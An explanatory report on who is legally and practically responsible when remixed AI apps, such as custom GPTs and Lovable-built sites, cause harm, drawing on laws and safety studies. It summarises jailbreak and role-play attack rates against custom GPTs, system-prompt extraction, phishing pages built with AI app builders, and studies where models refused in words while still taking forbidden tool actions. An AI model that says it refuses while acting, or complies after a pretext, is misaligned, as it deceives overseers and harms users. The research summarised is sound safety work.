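California's SB 243 is the law that fits Sam best. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to people in the state. It covers AI that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The operator must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual content.

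SB 243 does not exempt small operators or free services. If the cousin offered Sam to Californians through a website, the cousin would probably be the operator, and deleting the line about the counsellor without replacing it could break the law. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Even $1,000 would be a lot of money for a student, though little compared with the harm it might have to cover. If Sam were a custom GPT, there would be a strong case that OpenAI was the operator, because it makes the service available and does not let the builder see the conversations.

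AB 316, another California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That argument treats AI as if it could bear responsibility itself, a tendency that *No One to Blame* (2026) lists among the conditions that defeat accountability. The law names no single responsible party, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or should share the blame with someone else. The agency could not defend itself by saying that the software chose the marks, but it could still say that the lab sold it a biased model.

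The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, sites and apps that mainly host users' material have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act therefore gives duties to both the person who publishes the image and the platform that hosts it, but it does not directly make the lab or the maker of a "nudify" tool responsible for the removal. Someone who builds a picture-sharing site without code could be bound by the 48-hour deadline without expecting it.

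Federal law may also shield companies from some claims. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers text that an AI writes. Some argue that it can, because a model, like a search engine, responds to what users type and draws on material that other people wrote. Others argue that it doesn't, because a company loses the protection if it helps create or develop the information, even in part, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it should not protect generative AI.

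The second argument seems stronger for a lab, since nobody else chose the words of the reply. Hosting companies have a better case for protection under Section 230. If Lovable hosts Sam but another company's model writes the messages, Lovable can say that both the instructions and the replies came from someone else. Its case would be weaker if it had supplied the prompt or promoted Sam to teenagers. Section 230 could therefore protect Lovable, which could take Sam offline in minutes, while the cousin and the lab would have to defend the case.

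Two bills introduced in the Senate in 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide, making developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A company that deployed a system could also become liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI, if the developers publish enough information about it. That would leave more of the responsibility with the professional, but the bill offers little guidance for amateurs like the cousin.

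### The three apps compared

The table below assumes that the tutor is a Gem, the cousin runs Sam as a free website built with Lovable, the tutoring agency sells marking through its own site, and each app has users where the relevant law applies. Several entries depend on questions that courts have not yet decided.

| Law | Revision tutor | Sam, the teenage companion | Essay marker for mock exams |
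|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: disclosure | Google bound; teacher probably escapes | Cousin probably escapes if Sam is a hobby; lab escapes as supplier of the model | Agency bound if pupils use the site directly |
| EU AI Act: high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Nobody bound while it only supports learning | Nobody bound; companions are not on the list | Agency bound; lab and Lovable must assist; school may escape if it only receives marks |
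| EU Product Liability Directive | Google bound if a defect injures someone; teacher probably escapes | Lab, and perhaps Lovable, bound for defects in their own software; cousin probably escapes | All escape if the only loss is a wrong mark |
| EU Digital Services Act | Google must act on reports of illegal content | Lovable must do the same, but need not search for it | Lovable has the same duty, which does not help with wrong marks |
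| UK Online Safety Act, on Ofcom's reading | Google bound for Gems shared with other users | All may escape, subject to the planned extension | All probably escape |
| California SB 243 | All probably escape; it is not a companion | Cousin bound as operator; lab and Lovable probably escape | All escape |
| California AB 316 | Google, teacher and school cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Lab and cousin cannot do so | Lab and agency cannot do so |
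| US Take It Down Act | Nobody bound unless someone publishes an intimate image | The same; removal duty only if Sam's site mainly hosts users' material | The same as for the tutor |
| US Section 230 | Google has a weak claim to protection for Gemini's replies | Lovable has the best claim; cousin and lab have weaker ones | Agency has a weak claim, because it presents the marks as its own |

The gap is biggest for Sam. As a Gem, the app is covered by Google's disclosure duty in the EU and Google's duties to children in the UK. As a free website, it may lose both, although the model and instructions are the same and the teenagers are just as vulnerable. California is the exception, because SB 243 depends on what the app does and who offers it, whether or not they run a business.

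The EU could close the gap by making the platform responsible until a builder formally accepts the provider's role. Its product liability law already has a similar fallback. If a victim cannot identify a manufacturer or other responsible business in the EU, the distributor can become liable unless it names one within a month. In Sam's case, this rule would require Lovable to supply the AI notice, and perhaps a basic crisis message, for every hobbyist's chatbot. Lovable could easily add these to its templates, but it would have more difficulty adding them to a site whose code the cousin had moved to another host, so the duty would have to pass to the new host along with the site.

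## Whether safeguards survive customisation

If Sam gives a dangerous reply to a girl who has stopped eating, the cause may be the cousin's instructions or the underlying model. One way to find out is to send the same message to Sam and to the model without Sam's instructions. If both reply equally badly, the cousin didn't create the problem by remixing the tutor. If only Sam replies badly, the lab has a better case for blaming the cousin. Researchers have made this comparison with hundreds of real custom GPTs, though not on eating disorders.

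### 782 custom GPTs and the models underneath

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested custom GPTs against three of OpenAI's rules at the time, which banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, the use of GPTs to compromise other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. The researchers searched the GPT Store for words connected with each rule, such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework", and collected 821 GPTs in under 25 minutes. They dropped 19 that had no description and 20 that failed for technical reasons, which left 782.

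The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the title and description of each GPT and had it write ten requests tailored to that GPT. Five asked directly for something the rules forbade, such as help monitoring a person's online activity without consent. The other five hid the request in a story or role-play. The main experiment used only the direct requests. In a trial, three of the researchers had largely agreed on which replies to direct requests broke the rules, but they agreed little more than would be expected by chance on replies to the disguised ones.

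GPT-4o also judged the replies. Because OpenAI's rules were short and vague, the researchers wrote longer versions with examples of what was and wasn't allowed. The judge read the request, the reply and the longer rule, then gave a verdict and a brief reason. A GPT failed if any of its five replies broke the rule.

To check the judge, one person labelled 40 pairs of requests and replies without seeing its verdicts. The judge scored an F1 of 0.975, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (how many of the replies it flagged really broke a rule) with recall (how many of the rule-breaking replies it caught):

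F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The judge's accuracy was also 97.5%, or one mistake in 40 pairs. That is a good result, but the test was small, and a judge that was wrong 10% of the time could have matched it with a little luck. GPT-4o also wrote the requests and was one of the models compared, so any blind spot it had could have affected every stage.

Of the 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7%) broke a rule at least once. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Romantic GPTs typically acted as a partner, and some advertised similar chatbots elsewhere. Academic GPTs wrote whole essays on request, including a popular one described only as a tool for searching and summarising documents. One cybersecurity GPT helped with monitoring software for a network administrator, refused when told that the person being watched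 hadn't consented, and helped again when consent wasn't mentioned.

Then came the comparison. The researchers sent the same requests to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with no custom GPT in between, and completed 688 of the 782 sets. The results for GPT-4 were:

| | GPT-4 alone passed | GPT-4 alone failed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT passed | 292 | 14 |
| Custom GPT failed | 34 | 348 |

Custom GPTs and GPT-4 on its own received the same verdict in 93% of cases, and the figure for GPT-4o was almost the same. When a custom GPT failed a test, GPT-4 on its own failed it too 91% of the time. Customisation raised the number of failures from 362 to 382, or from about 53% to 56%. In 34 cases only the custom GPT failed, and in 14 only GPT-4 did. The increase is small but probably real, since random disagreements would have split more evenly. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that most violations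 came from the base model and that customisation tended to amplify them. A few problems came from the builders. Some romantic GPTs had personas or links to outside services that never appeared when the researchers used the model alone.

A pass-or-fail verdict can hide much of the amplification, because a GPT that breaks the rule in one reply out of five gets the same verdict as one that breaks it in all five. Sam could break the rule several times as often as the underlying model without this comparison showing any difference.

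Not every failure by the base model is a failed safeguard. The ban on romantic companions was a rule about what builders could make, and ChatGPT writes essays for almost anyone who asks, so the model probably had little trained resistance in either area for a builder to remove. Labs do train models to refuse help with spying and phishing, and the cybersecurity GPTs, which faced requests of that kind, passed 92.6% of the time. This suggests that trained refusals mostly survive customisation when people ask plainly. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search words for this group included "code" and "coding", and many of these GPTs were probably ordinary programming assistants whose builders had no reason to weaken anything.

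### Why 58.7% is not a rate of harm

The 58.7% is the share of GPTs that broke a rule at least once when researchers tried to make them. Most people who open a homework GPT aren't trying to make it break rules, and some violations, such as writing a student's essay, don't injure anyone the way bad advice to a sick child might.

The figure also depends on the length of the test. If every GPT broke a rule in 16% of its replies to such requests, and each reply were independent of the others, the chance of at least one violation in *n* replies would be 1 − 0.84ⁿ. With one request, 16% of the GPTs would fail, with five, 58%, and with ten, 83%, even though the chatbots would be equally dangerous in each test. Real GPTs vary far more than this, as the gap between the romantic and cybersecurity groups shows, but the same effect applies to any test that fails a GPT for a single violation.

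The figure also doesn't describe the GPT Store as a whole, because the researchers searched for GPTs that seemed likely to break the rules. They call it a lower bound on violations, since longer conversations or cleverer requests might expose more. That is reasonable, but the bound applies to how many of these GPTs *can* break a rule, and the number of people they harm could be much smaller.

### What a hostile user can get

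Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe by design?*, took a random 5% sample from a large catalogue of custom GPTs. Of the 16,717 GPTs in the sample, 14,904 were still available. Software sent each of these a fixed set of requests designed to defeat its safeguards in seven ways. The researchers concluded that over 95% of the GPTs lacked adequate protection.

Role-play attacks worked on about 97% of the customised apps tested. More than 92% of the apps revealed their builders' instructions, 91% produced phishing material, and around 69% wrote malicious code. The least successful kind of attack worked on 6%.

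A random sample gives a better picture of the store than a search for "girlfriend" does, but these attacks show what a determined user could extract, not what ordinary users would meet. In the smaller study, only 7.4% of the cybersecurity GPTs failed, a striking difference even though the two tests used different requests and standards. Trained refusals probably stop most people who ask plainly but far fewer of those who keep trying. The girl talking to Sam isn't trying to trick it, so the 95% figure is a poor measure of her safety. It matters more for someone who wants a phishing email and will use any chatbot that writes one.

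Most of these GPTs would reveal their instructions to a stranger who prompted them in the right way. This matters for remixing because a builder who never shares a GPT's settings may assume that nobody can copy it.

The longer preprint of this study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), also tested the attacks on eight of OpenAI's own models. Each was vulnerable to between one and three of the seven kinds of attack, and none produced phishing material. Ogundoyin and colleagues concluded that customising a model makes it more vulnerable. That seems to conflict with the 93% match in the smaller study, but the preprint's comparison between models and GPTs is rough. It compares a single yes-or-no result for each model on each kind of attack with the share of thousands of GPTs that were vulnerable, and most of the eight models were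 newer than the ones behind those GPTs.

Another finding is better evidence that builders affect an app's safety. The most resistant and most vulnerable GPTs ran on the same two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but the resistant ones typically had stricter instructions, with clear limits and a warning to reject manipulation. So a builder can strengthen a model's protection as well as weaken it, and a remixer who deletes an odd-looking instruction may remove what made the app safer than others.

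### Where the conversation leaves the lab

When a custom GPT uses an action to call an outside service, the lab's protection does not extend to that service. The builder lists the fields the service requires, such as a city or an email address, and the model fills them in from what the user has typed.

In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues studied 5,286 GPTs with actions, picked out from about 343,000 GPTs in two catalogues. The actions contained 44,102 fields, or API parameters, and about 35% of these could carry sensitive or personal data. A third of that group were for web addresses and the user's language, which are often harmless, but 5,083 of the fields could carry a whole message or conversation, and 779 were for passwords.

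The researchers then compared the fields with each GPT's privacy policy. Only 15% of the GPTs had a policy that fully disclosed the data their actions could collect, and another 43% had one that disclosed some of it. About 38% had no working policy, or had one that mentioned none of the relevant data. The rest had policies that the software couldn't process because they weren't in English.

Even the 15% figure makes disclosure look better than it is, because 753 of the 792 GPTs with full disclosure had no fields for personal data, leaving 39 that did. At least 3,879 GPTs in the study could send some kind of personal data, so only about 1% of them disclosed everything they might send.

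Carrillo and colleagues also ran a live test with three small services of their own that copied actions from the store. The weather service received only the location that the user had typed. The CV service received a value for every field that the model could fill, so a builder could get more data by requesting more fields. The third service had a field for the user's original message, and its description included an instruction to mask names and other sensitive details, but the model sent the whole message unmasked.

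The builder who wrote the original description apparently believed it protected people, but the instruction did nothing. Someone who can't read code has few other ways to protect them. If the cousin connected Sam to an online mood diary with a field like that one, the girl's message about not eating could reach a company she had never heard of. She would have approved the connection, but the approval step in the study didn't let people preview exactly what ChatGPT would send.

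Disclosure was still poor in January 2026, when Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood collected data on 6,233 medical GPTs for *Do No Harm?* (2026). They found 170 with actions, and 57% of those had no accessible privacy policy, although many medical GPTs invite people to describe their symptoms.

### How much a builder's wording matters to newer models

The first three studies describe GPTs that ran on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. OpenAI has since moved custom GPTs to newer models, so the exact percentages are out of date. The privacy findings are probably the least outdated, because they depend mainly on the fields builders chose and the policies they wrote.

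The 2026 study of medical GPTs is more recent, but it can't show whether builders made the answers better or worse, because it compared the GPTs with ten open-source medical models, not with ChatGPT without customisation. It sampled 1,500 of the GPTs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 49.8% of them as breaking OpenAI's policies. Gemini assessed their names, descriptions and suggested opening questions, so this figure reflects how builders presented the GPTs, not what the GPTs told patients. The study also put the same clinical question to each GPT five times. About a quarter scored 0.8 or less out of 1 for the accuracy and quality of their answers, and five GPTs declined to give medical advice.

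Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran a more direct test by keeping the request the same and changing only the builder's instructions. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools for looking up or exporting records in fields such as education, employment and finance, then asked each model to do things it shouldn't. They tried three versions of the system prompt, the instructions that an app sends ahead of the user's message. In the first, they simply told the model to use its tools to help. In the second, they added a reminder to check that each action was authorised. In the third, they told the model to call tools early and often to give the fullest answer.

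Changing this wording changed the share of tests in which the model attempted no forbidden action, by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. None of the three versions asked the model to do harm. A builder who wanted a thorough, helpful assistant could easily write the last version without suspecting that it affected safety.

Models also sometimes refused in words while using a tool to carry out the forbidden action. Cartagena and Teixeira recorded 219 such cases even with the safety reminder in place. When separate software blocked forbidden actions, less private information leaked, but the models attempted the actions just as often. A block outside the model therefore has an advantage over an instruction, because it works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

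*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) looked more closely at this gap between words and actions. It tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests each, both in ordinary chat and with tools available, including one that could change a pupil's grade. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused in chat, and the share of those refused requests that still led to an unsafe action once the model had tools.

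| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe action, neutral instructions | Unsafe action, safety reminder | Unsafe action, encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Across all three kinds of instructions, between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe action. The safety reminder helped every model, though Mistral only barely. Encouragement to use tools made Mistral and Command R less safe but made the other three safer. So the effect of an instruction can change when the lab moves an app to a different model.

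Command R's low figures partly reflect how rarely it used its tools. When it did use them in response to a harmful request under ordinary conditions, the action was always unsafe. The requests with tools were also worded differently from the chat versions, which may account for some of the gap. These models are fairly small and much less capable than the leading ones.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal, and found that it was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented some of the unsafe actions, mostly because the model stopped using tools altogether. The safeguards that labs train into models for conversation seem to carry over only partly to tool use, and the weakening of this pattern is only part of the reason.

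*History Anchors* (2026) tested other leading models and found an even larger effect from a small change. The models had to choose among four possible actions in 100 invented scenarios. After the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt, models that had mostly chosen safely picked a harmful action more than nine times out of ten. Two of the models had often chosen harmful actions before the change, so the added sentence doesn't explain all the harmful choices.

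These tests were artificial and mostly about actions, so they don't show how Sam would answer a child in distress. They do show that a safeguard built into a model can be present in every app that uses the model but much stronger in some than in others. In a product liability claim over Sam, such results could support both the lab's argument about the cousin's cheerful instructions and the parents' reply to it.

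### Instructions that travel and instructions that stay behind

OpenAI and Google are now moving people's custom assistants to skills and plugins. Early research on skills has mostly covered security faults, not whether assistants still refuse harmful requests. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected from two public marketplaces in December 2025 and found high-severity problems in 5.2%. It could not include 7,353 skills that had already disappeared, which may have included some of the worst. According to *Context Matters* (2026), 26.1% of the same 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability, such as a route for sending data out.

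The marketplaces' own scans disagree widely. *Context Matters* reports that ClawHub's scan marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, while SkillsDirectory's marked 6%. Either some marketplaces contain many dangerous skills or their scanners raise many false alarms. The figures show that a remix can add dangers as well as remove safeguards. For example, someone who copies a skill for its writing style may also copy an instruction that sends their files to a stranger. The figures don't show how well OpenAI's review works, because its plugin directory is separate from these marketplaces.

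Other instructions are in the system prompt of a lab's own chat product and don't carry over to apps that others build on the same model. These instructions can include many protections. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and classified 3,249 instructions as protecting users or working against them. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 24% covered all eight areas they checked, which included privacy, honesty about being an AI and preventing harm. About 40% had at least one instruction that worked against users.

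Anthropic's products averaged 62 protective instructions each, while some other companies' products averaged fewer than five. One of Anthropic's instructions tells Claude to respond to a person's distress before any other request. A website that calls Claude through the API gets the trained model but not the chat product's instructions, so its builder has to write new ones, and an amateur is unlikely to think of as many. The number of instructions doesn't measure how well they work, as the failed request to mask names shows, but it suggests that a builder who leaves the chat product loses more than an age check and a crisis banner.

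Some builders remove protections on purpose. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a Shanghai court sent two developers to prison for rewriting an AI companion app's system prompt to get around its ethical limits and produce prohibited content for profit. The cousin's deletion was a very different act, but it also changed the system prompt.

### What each route keeps

The table is based on these findings and on how each product works. The evidence is strongest for custom GPTs. None of the studies above tested Gems, Claude artifacts or OpenAI's new plugins, so those entries are inferences.

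| Route | Carries over | Can weaken | Vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied Gem or custom GPT | The model's training, the lab's filters and account monitoring, and the chat product's protections | Refusals, if the new instructions make the model more eager or give it a persona | Any protective sentence that the remixer deletes |
| Assistant or plugin with an outside service | The same protections, within the chat | Refusals, when the model can act as well as talk | The lab's control over data that the service has received |
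| Skill from a stranger | The protections of whichever assistant loads it | Refusals, if the skill's instructions push against them | Whatever safety instructions the copier removes |
| Copied artifact that calls Claude | The model's training, sign-in, and the lab's filters and monitoring | Refusals, as with a custom GPT | Warnings that belong to the chat window, and any safety instruction that the remixer removes from the code |
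| Website that calls the same model through an API | The model's training and the lab's filters | Refusals, and the lab's ability to pick out one end user | The chat product's instructions, age checks and crisis messages, unless the builder replaces them |
| Website that switches to another lab's model | Only what the builder wrote | The effect of those instructions, which may work differently on the new model | All of the first lab's safeguards |
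| Finished website with no AI in it | Only protections written into the code | Nothing further, unless somebody edits the code | The model's safeguards, along with its abilities |

A remixed app that uses the same model keeps the safeguards trained into that model, although the new instructions may make them less reliable. If the app switches to a different model, it loses both the first model's safeguards and its abilities. The common claim that a remixed app inherits a model's abilities but not its safeguards is therefore wrong as a general rule. It is closest to true for an independent website that runs without the chat product's protections.

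Asking whether safeguards survive customisation also assumes that there was a safeguard to lose. Most of the custom GPTs that failed the 2025 test did something the underlying model would have done without customisation. Similarly, the agency's essay marker never had a protection against inflated grades, so no remixer could have removed one.

For Sam, the answer depends on facts that a fairly simple experiment could establish. Someone could write 50 conversations in which a teenager gradually reveals that she has stopped eating, then run each several times on the model alone, on the teacher's tutor, on Sam, and on Sam with the line about the counsellor restored. If the model alone handled the conversations badly, the lab would have the most to fix. If Sam did badly only without that line, the cousin's edit would be the cause.

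## Who could have stopped the misuse of app builders

Testing Sam against its underlying model would show whether a remix made a chatbot's replies worse, but most of the best-documented harm from generated apps involves no chatbot. Criminals have used Lovable and similar services to build websites that steal passwords, and honest builders have published apps that let strangers read other people's private messages. These cases are documented well enough to examine what the lab, the platform and the builder each knew, and what preventing the harm would have required of them.

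Much of that record comes from companies that sell security. They have good access to the evidence, but they also benefit when customers are worried, so it matters exactly what they counted.

### Phishing sites on Lovable

Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or card details, usually with a message that links to an imitation of a real company's website. *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* (Proofpoint, August 2025) reported that Proofpoint had flagged tens of thousands of Lovable web addresses in emails as threats each month since February.

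In the largest campaign Proofpoint described, in February 2025, criminals sent hundreds of thousands of messages with links that led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page, affecting more than 5,000 organisations. In June, nearly 10,000 messages imitated the cryptocurrency service Aave, and nearly 3,500 imitated the delivery company UPS. In late July, a Lovable site posing as a German software company's download page spread malware. These figures count messages and addresses, and one site can have many addresses. Proofpoint did not report how many people lost money.

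At the time, anyone could copy, or "remix", a public project made on Lovable's free plan. The fake UPS site was based on one of these projects, which collected card details and passed them to the criminals. Someone else could have remixed it and asked Lovable in ordinary language to imitate a different company. Proofpoint reported the project and Lovable removed it, although removing the original does not necessarily remove any copies. Proofpoint also warned that criminals could remix honest people's sites in the same way.

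A remix also gives the lab's model fewer grounds for refusal. Whoever made the first fake UPS page had to ask for something that looked like UPS and collected card numbers, and a lab can train its model to refuse that. A remixer may only need to ask for a new logo and colour scheme. The model could still identify the purpose if it examined the whole project. When Proofpoint asked ChatGPT about a similar project, ChatGPT replied that deploying it would violate OpenAI's policies and probably the law. Lovable had every project in full, so it could have used a model to run the same check on each one before publishing it.

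### How much of the problem was the AI?

Criminals also need somewhere to put a fake page, and a free host with a respectable address is useful to them whether or not it offers AI. Trend Micro found 52 fake captcha sites on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify. These sites imitate the puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human, which made a scam look more trustworthy before sending people on to a phishing site. Vercel and Netlify are older hosting services, and Trend Micro suggests that criminals may know them better. The count is small and covers only one kind of page, but it is a reason not to treat Lovable's AI as the sole cause.

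Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared 2025 figures on how much people used different types of AI service and how often criminals misused each type for phishing.

| Type of AI service | Share of AI use | Share of AI services misused for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Website generators | 4.3% | 40.4% |
| Writing assistants | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| Chatbots | 13.2% | 10.5% |
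| Media generators | 24.5% | 8.4% |

Website generators' share of the misuse was about nine times their share of use, partly because phishers need websites and tools such as meeting assistants don't make them. The 40.4% figure is a share of misused AI services, not of all phishing, and Unit 42 did not say how many cases it was based on.

Even the writing assistants in the table served mainly as hosts. In the cases Unit 42 examined, criminals used them to display a simple page with a button, and there was no clear sign that AI had written any of it. A perfectly trained model might therefore have made no difference to those pages.

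Unit 42 also found that one popular website builder let people publish without verifying an email address or phone number. Another required a working email address, but didn't check that it belonged to the company named on the site. Unit 42's researchers used the second builder to prepare a plausible website for their own employer, but didn't publish it. They thought the real phishing pages they had found were fairly crude and might not fool most people, though they expected better ones as the tools improved.

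Platforms could have checked builders' identities, as OpenAI does for plugins. These checks would slow down a criminal who needs hundreds of sites much more than a dog groomer who needs one, though a determined criminal can use a stolen identity.

### What Guardio's benchmark measured

Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (April 2025) tested how much help a beginner with no technical skill could get from ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable. Researchers at Guardio, which sells protection against scams, opened free accounts and followed the same script with each product. The imaginary scam was a text message leading to a fake Microsoft sign-in page.

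The first stage tested whether the product would help at all. The second asked it to improve five parts of the scam, including the look of the page and where to host it. When a product refused, the script tried again with a pretext. The researchers gave points for each usable result, up to 380, so more points meant more help for the scammer. They then converted the points to a scale from 0 to 10 and reversed it:

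resistance = 10 × (1 − points ÷ 380)

A product that gave no help would score 10. The table includes the approximate points that each final score implies.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Lovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial compliance, points out of 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Help with hosting, points out of 20 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| Total points implied, out of 380 | 76 | 217 | 312 |
| Final resistance, out of 10 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

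The final scores combine how willing a product was to help with how capable it was. Lovable received 19 points for hosting because it puts every page online automatically. However carefully it screened its customers' requests, it would have scored badly on hosting unless it had refused to make the page.

The initial compliance scores are better evidence about safeguards. ChatGPT and Claude both refused at first, then complied when given a pretext. Lovable built the fake page immediately. It declined to help send the messages or store stolen passwords, but later in the test it built a system to store the passwords. Gupta and colleagues found a similar mismatch between verbal refusals and actions in open-weight models.

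Guardio described all three as AI models, but Lovable is a product that runs on models built by AI labs. In May 2025, a month after the benchmark, Lovable (2025) announced that Claude 4 was handling most of its prompts. Guardio did not identify the model Lovable used during the test. If it was an earlier Claude, much of the difference between Claude's score of 4.3 and Lovable's 1.8 must have come from what Lovable had built around the model, including its automatic hosting. That would make Lovable more responsible for the difference, though Anthropic would still have to explain why Claude scored so low in its own chat product.

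This was one scenario, scored by the company that designed it, so a gap of half a point would mean little, but the gap between ChatGPT and Lovable is too large to dismiss for those reasons. The scores describe products from early 2025 and cannot be used to rank the models that Lovable uses now.

Journalists with no security product to sell also found weaknesses in the labs' safeguards. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots mostly refused requests that openly aimed to defraud older people, but Reuters concluded that their training against wrongdoing was often ineffective. A platform that relied entirely on its lab to stop phishing would therefore have taken a considerable risk.

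### Lovable's safeguards since July 2025

Lovable told Proofpoint that it introduced two protections in July 2025. One checks requests as people type them, to stop malicious sites before they exist, and the other scans published projects every day. Lovable's trust and safety team had already discovered a group of hundreds of phishing domains when Proofpoint reported its findings, and Lovable took the group down that same week.

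Guardio showed publicly in April how easily a beginner could make a phishing site, before the UPS and Aave campaigns in June. That warning weakens any defence that Lovable could not have known. Proofpoint's researchers also made working phishing sites on Lovable that year without meeting any obstacle. Nobody can prove that the July protections would have stopped the June campaigns.

Lovable later hired Guardio, which had criticized it. Guardio announced that it now scans every site created on Lovable so that Lovable can remove malicious ones before anyone visits them, and says this prevents millions of harmful visits. As Lovable's supplier, Guardio is no longer an independent judge of Lovable's safety. Proofpoint and Wiz, another security company that has investigated AI-built apps, now also have closer ties to Lovable. According to Lovable's *Blog*, all three companies became founding members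 of the Blueprint Alliance, an industry group, in September 2026.

Some phishing sites still get through the scans. Google Threat Intelligence Group found the COINBAIT pages, apparently built with Lovable, in November 2025. In May 2026, the security company RedAccess found Lovable sites that imitated Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Lovable said it had started to review and remove them. To judge how well the scans work, one would also need to know how many sites they block.

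Stricter scanning would harm some honest builders. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people publish 100,000 sites a day and 500 are for phishing. A scanner that catches 90% of the phishing sites and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones will flag 450 phishing sites and about 500 honest ones. If the platform deletes everything the scanner flags, more than half of the people who lose their sites will have done nothing wrong. If staff instead spend five minutes reviewing each flagged site, the work will take about 80 hours a day, or ten full-time people. A large platform could afford that, but 50 phishing sites would still get through.

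Besides training its model, Anthropic could use its position as Lovable's supplier. It could refuse to supply any app builder that publishes sites without scanning them, much as Apple holds the company behind an iPhone app responsible for the mini apps inside it. Anthropic would not have to identify phishers itself. However, the threat would be limited because Lovable already offers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI for the AI features in its customers' apps, and a platform with several suppliers can replace one that makes demands. The labs would have more influence if they all made the same demand.

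### Moltbook's missing rules

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents (programs that act on people's behalf) post and reply to one another. It became famous within days in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written a line of its code and that AI had turned his plan into a working site.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company's researchers found Moltbook's database open to anyone. It took them only minutes of browsing the site like ordinary visitors. The database held 35,000 email addresses, private messages from 4,060 conversations, and 1.5 million access tokens that would have let a stranger take over any agent's account. Some of the messages contained keys to people's OpenAI accounts, so a mistake at Moltbook could have cost them money elsewhere. Strangers could also edit any post on the site.

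The cause was that Moltbook's database had no *row-level security*, which means rules about which records each visitor may read or change. The database ran on Supabase, a service that many generated apps use. A Supabase app can let the visitor's browser connect to the database directly, using a key that anyone can see. This is safe if the builder has set up those rules, but without them the key gives anyone access to everything in the database.

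Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook finished the repairs about three hours later, at 01:00 on 1 February. The first fix covered three tables of data, but the researchers later found that they could still change posts, and then found more tables that were still open. Without their free expert help, Schlicht might not have known what to ask for.

A second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault. He told Schlicht about it and offered to help, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*. The news site 404 Media then confirmed the exposure by changing O'Reilly's own Moltbook account with his permission, so Wiz is not the only source.

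It makes more sense to hold Schlicht responsible than the cousin. He ran a service attracting worldwide attention, and he could have paid someone to examine it before inviting people to connect their agents. Wiz also points to AI coding assistants, which could add row-level security whenever they set up a Supabase database, and to hosting platforms, which could check for unsafe settings before publishing an app. Either change could have prevented the problem, and would protect thousands of builders who have never heard of row-level security.

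### The same mistake in thousands of apps

Lovable had this problem before Moltbook existed. According to an official vulnerability record from May 2025, reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), weak row-level security in Lovable let outsiders read or change the databases of sites made with it. The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. A social media post collected on the same page reports that a researcher scanned 1,645 Lovable apps and found that anyone could read the databases of 170, or about one in ten.

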